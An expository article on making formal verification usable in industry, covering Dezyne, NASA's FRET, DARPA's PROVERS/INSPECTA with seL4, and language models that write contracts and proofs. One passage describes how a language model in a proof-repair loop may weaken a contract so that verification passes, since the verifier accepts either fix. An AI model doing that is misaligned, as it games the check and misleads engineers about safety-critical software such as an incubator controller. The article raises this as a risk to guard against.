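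Chiari and colleagues interviewed seven Dezyne users from companies that included ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. The users reported that the tool greatly changed how they design software but had only minor effects on development and operation, and that they spent less effort looking for defects. They dealt with state explosion by splitting components that were too large to check. Dezyne avoids most of the combined states by checking each part against the other's interface, which leaves out internal details. One developer had always managed to split models until each took only minutes to verify.

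Chiari and colleagues call Dezyne's learning curve "arguably quite flat" for experienced programmers, but their interviewees found the approach difficult to learn, especially for complex algorithms. The interviewees also wanted researchers to make scalability a high priority, possibly because splitting components takes time.

Verum's management selected the interview candidates, and one of the researchers works for Verum. Every interviewee had at least six months' experience with the tool, so the study excluded anyone who gave up in the first month. The study shows that a hidden model checker can become part of normal industrial work, but not what share of engineers would keep using it.

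The interviews give some support to all three rival explanations. The engineers use a model checker whose notation they don't have to write, as the tool explanation predicts. They still had to learn a different way of designing, which fits the training explanation. All seven said that formal methods definitely shorten the time to market, but five thought that engineers can assess the quality of complex systems without them, so the engineers seem to use Dezyne because it saves time.

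Experience does not remove the problems of a hard-to-use tool. In *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026), 13 of 16 users of security-protocol verifiers rated their own expertise as advanced or deep. Nine of the 16 said the hardest part of learning the tools was dealing with runs that were slow or never finished, a problem that more training in logic would not solve.

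### Requirements in restricted English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) helps users state a property before it is checked. It translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies FRET to a robot that helps people get dressed, explains that other tools can use the resulting formulas for checking, and that FRET can also test whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements.

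Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added probabilities, partly because many autonomous systems contain learned components. They tried the new version on a perception system for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing at the aerospace group RTX. One requirement concerns runway incursions, such as a vehicle on the runway when an aircraft needs it. With a variable renamed for clarity, it reads:

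whenever incursion RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected

FRET turns this into

P≥1[G (incursion → P>0.9999[F≤10 incursionDetected])]

| Part of the requirement | Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| whenever incursion | G (incursion → …) | At every moment when there is an incursion |
| with probability > 0.9999 | P>0.9999[…] | The chance of what follows must exceed 99.99 per cent |
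| within 10 ticks | F≤10 | Now or at one of the next ten time steps |
| satisfy incursionDetected | incursionDetected | The detector reports the incursion |

The outer P≥1 requires the whole statement to hold with probability 1. PRISM can check the formula against a probabilistic model.

Mavridou and colleagues applied the probability only to the response and its timing. This avoids a problem with requirements such as "with probability > 0.9999, every incursion leads to a detection", where the probability covers the whole statement. If incursions occurred in one take-off out of 100,000, a detector that never worked would satisfy that requirement, because 99.999 per cent of take-offs would have no incursion to detect.

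The engineer still has to choose the right words. "Upon incursion" would require a detection within ten ticks of the start of the incursion, whereas "whenever incursion" imposes that requirement again at every tick while the incursion lasts. If a vehicle stays on the runway for 15 ticks and the detector reports it only at the third tick, this satisfies the "upon" version but not the "whenever" version, because no further report follows in the ten ticks after the fourth tick.

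FRET could express 334 of the 391 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected (85 per cent), and five patterns accounted for about 70 per cent of those. An engineer may therefore need to learn only a few forms. The researchers also found a mistake in their translator, which at first made requirements too weak when a mode of operation never ended. An automated comparison with randomly generated models exposed the mistake, which they could easily have missed by reading the formulas, despite their experience in formal logic. They corrected the translator, so users did not have to find the mistake themselves.

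The RTX partner said that FRET made this work accessible to "typical engineers without much formal methods background". Because the partner was an expert in formal logic, this was a prediction about other people. The partner said the learning period was short, but warned that conditions and modes require more than a novice's intuition. Confirming what the 21 requirements meant took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, or nearly an hour and a half per requirement.

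In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an earlier case study on an aircraft engine controller, the industrial partner called FRET "very easy to use" and valued it because it forces people to think about what a requirement means. Users get that benefit even if they don't run a model checker afterwards. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* reports that the researchers' experience in such case studies led directly to improvements in the tool, so FRET's early users also helped develop it.

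### PROVERS and INSPECTA

DARPA's *PROVERS* describes the programme that the BAE Systems team took part in. The programme aims to build proofs into the normal development process with as little disruption as possible. It also aims to reduce proof repair, the work of fixing a proof after someone changes the code. It lasts 42 months, in three phases. Some teams develop tools and platforms, a red team imitates attackers, and a separate federally funded research centre evaluates the results.

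Collins Aerospace, which belongs to RTX, leads another PROVERS project, INSPECTA. Cofer, in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, describes a plan to rebuild the mission computer for small air-launched drones from separate parts, some of them verified. The tool chain works as follows:

1. An engineer describes the system's components and connections in a design language such as SysML.
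2. She attaches a contract to each component, which says what it may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs.
3. A program generates code from the design, and a verifier checks whether each component's code meets its contract.
4. The components run in separate partitions on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

The team is building these checks into the automatic process that compiles and tests software after each change. As with Dezyne, the contracts let engineers check one component at a time.

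*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes the first integration, which used the existing RapidEdge software. An operator gives RapidEdge a goal, and the software on each drone coordinates with the other drones and issues commands for speed, bank and climb. The INSPECTA team ran RapidEdge unmodified in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. It completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation that included a real processor board. Two RapidEdge applications did not fit on the single processor core available, so they ran elsewhere in the simulation.

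This demonstrated isolation. seL4 confines the virtual machine to its permitted memory and connections, so an attacker who took over RapidEdge could not use it to reach protected software in other partitions. The team did not verify RapidEdge's decisions. If RapidEdge ordered one drone to turn into another, seL4 would pass on the command through the permitted connection.

Isolation helps non-specialists because somebody else has already done the proof. RapidEdge's programmers did not have to write a contract or change their code, but they would have to do more to get guarantees about what the software does. Cofer lists a firewall and a behaviour monitor among the planned additions, which would bring the design closer to runtime assurance. Defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to adoption, according to the abstract of Cofer's July 2026 talk in CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional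 Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026).

### Language models that write contracts and proofs

Language models could do much of the writing that engineers resist. A model reads a requirement in English and drafts a contract, then writes the code and any annotations the verifier needs. If the verifier rejects the result, the model gets the error message and tries again. The model can make many mistakes in code and proofs without doing harm, because a separate program checks every attempt.

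*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) presents a pipeline for safety-critical software written by AI. Automatic translations produce the formal models, so developers work only in Java.

*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model in the INSPECTA tool chain. The example was the Isolette, an infant incubator whose requirements fill 37 pages of a longer document. With ordinary prompting, the model could not finish any contract task. The team then gave it reusable rules for turning English into contracts, such as one for translating "if this condition holds, the output shall have this value".

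| | Prompting only | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contract tasks | None finished | All finished |
| Time | 33 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Text read by the model, in tokens (word fragments) | 19 million | 4.9 million |
| Text written by the model, in tokens | 85,000 | 51,800 |

In a second experiment, the model repaired about 17 initial type errors in the incubator's program, and the program then passed every verification check. This took less than 20 minutes, and a person gave only high-level approval.

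A success rate of 100 per cent on one incubator, the Isolette, is weak evidence of how the method would perform on another system. Tahat and colleagues call the Isolette their "first golden example", and their method extracts its rules from such examples, so the test may have favoured the rules. They also used a newer version of the language model with the rules than without them, so the effects of the rules and the newer model cannot be separated. The set contained just over 40 contracts, and contracts for a single device are not independent trials. Even if they were, the 3/n rule would allow a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent. The team plans to try a different system next.

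### Whether the specification is right

As with any formal proof, the result is only as good as the property, which here is the contract. Suppose an incubator must turn the heat on below a lower temperature limit, turn it off above an upper limit and leave it unchanged in between. A language model drafts this contract:

assume temperature < lower limit; guarantee heat = on

A program that never turns the heat off satisfies the contract, so the verifier would correctly report success even though the incubator would overheat. Somebody could notice the two missing cases only by comparing the contract with the original requirement and with what an infant needs.

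The repair loop can make this worse, because when a proof fails, weakening the contract is often easier than correcting the program, and the verifier accepts either. Engineers can guard against this by letting the model change code and annotations freely but requiring a person to approve any change to a contract.

People make such mistakes too. One of the RTX requirements published by Mavridou and colleagues specifies in English a probability greater than "0.99%", or 0.0099, while its structured version has greater than 0.9999. The engineers presumably wanted the structured version, but FRET would have translated 0.0099 just as faithfully. A Dezyne user interviewed by Chiari and colleagues described the main problem as "Am I modelling the right thing?"

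Automation may therefore shift the work of verification to human reviewers rather than remove it. If a person needs ten minutes to review each contract, reviewing 40 takes almost seven hours, while the model writes them in 25 minutes. Reviewing a short contract takes less skill than writing a proof, but the reviewer must understand the device, and is usually an engineer without formal-methods training.

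### Conventional code and learned components

Nearly all of this experience concerns conventional code. The incubator is a thermostat with alarms. Dezyne does not support decimal numbers or probabilities, which matter for neural networks. A Dezyne programmer could connect a trained network as an external component with an interface, but would have to ensure that the network followed that interface. seL4 can isolate a network as effectively as any other program, because isolation does not depend on what the program computes.

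FRET comes closest to learned components, since the RTX system combines conventional and learned sensors. FRET made requirements for these components easier to write, but not to prove. One requirement is that, under ideal conditions, the system's estimate must always equal the true value. The formula is short, but someone has to define "ideal conditions", and the true value is unavailable in flight, as with perception contracts. PRISM can check the runway requirement, but engineers would still need representative data for the error rates in the model.

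Easier tools could spread quickly among engineers who write braking rules, switching logic and monitors, while those who train perception networks could still have the same gap in their evidence.

### A trial with outside engineers

The reactions of engineers outside the research teams come mostly from small, selected groups: seven Dezyne users, a few industrial partners of FRET, one team at BAE and the clients of Tyler's firm. None of these groups can be compared with similar engineers who received a different tool. DARPA's separate evaluation of PROVERS is more likely to provide such a comparison.

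Surveys may also miss people who use formal methods without calling them that. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* says that successes often go unrecognised because people still associate the term with early prototypes. A programmer who presses "verify" in Dezyne might say in a survey that she has never used a model checker. Researchers should therefore count completed checks in the software's logs.

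A randomised trial could separate the effect of easier tools from the effect of training. Suppose 80 teams with no formal-methods background, from companies unconnected with the tool's developers, work on their own conventional projects. Twenty receive a standard model checker, 20 an easier tool with the same checking power, 20 the standard tool with a short course, and 20 the easier tool with the course. After six months the researchers withdraw their support, and six months later they count the teams that still run checks.

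If 12 of the 20 teams with the easier tool alone are still using it, compared with four of the 20 with the standard one, the difficulty of the standard tool is an obstacle. If the tools made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. If only the course makes a difference, lack of training is the stronger explanation. If hardly anyone continues in any group, cost or incentives are more likely to be the cause.

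The researchers should record continued use, the hours spent and the serious faults found. They should also ask independent reviewers to judge the contracts without knowing which tool produced them. They could plant a few wrong contracts to see whether the teams notice.

Learned components need a separate trial with teams that build perception systems. Researchers in that trial should measure whether the easier tool leads teams to collect better evidence about their networks, such as error rates for each lighting condition.
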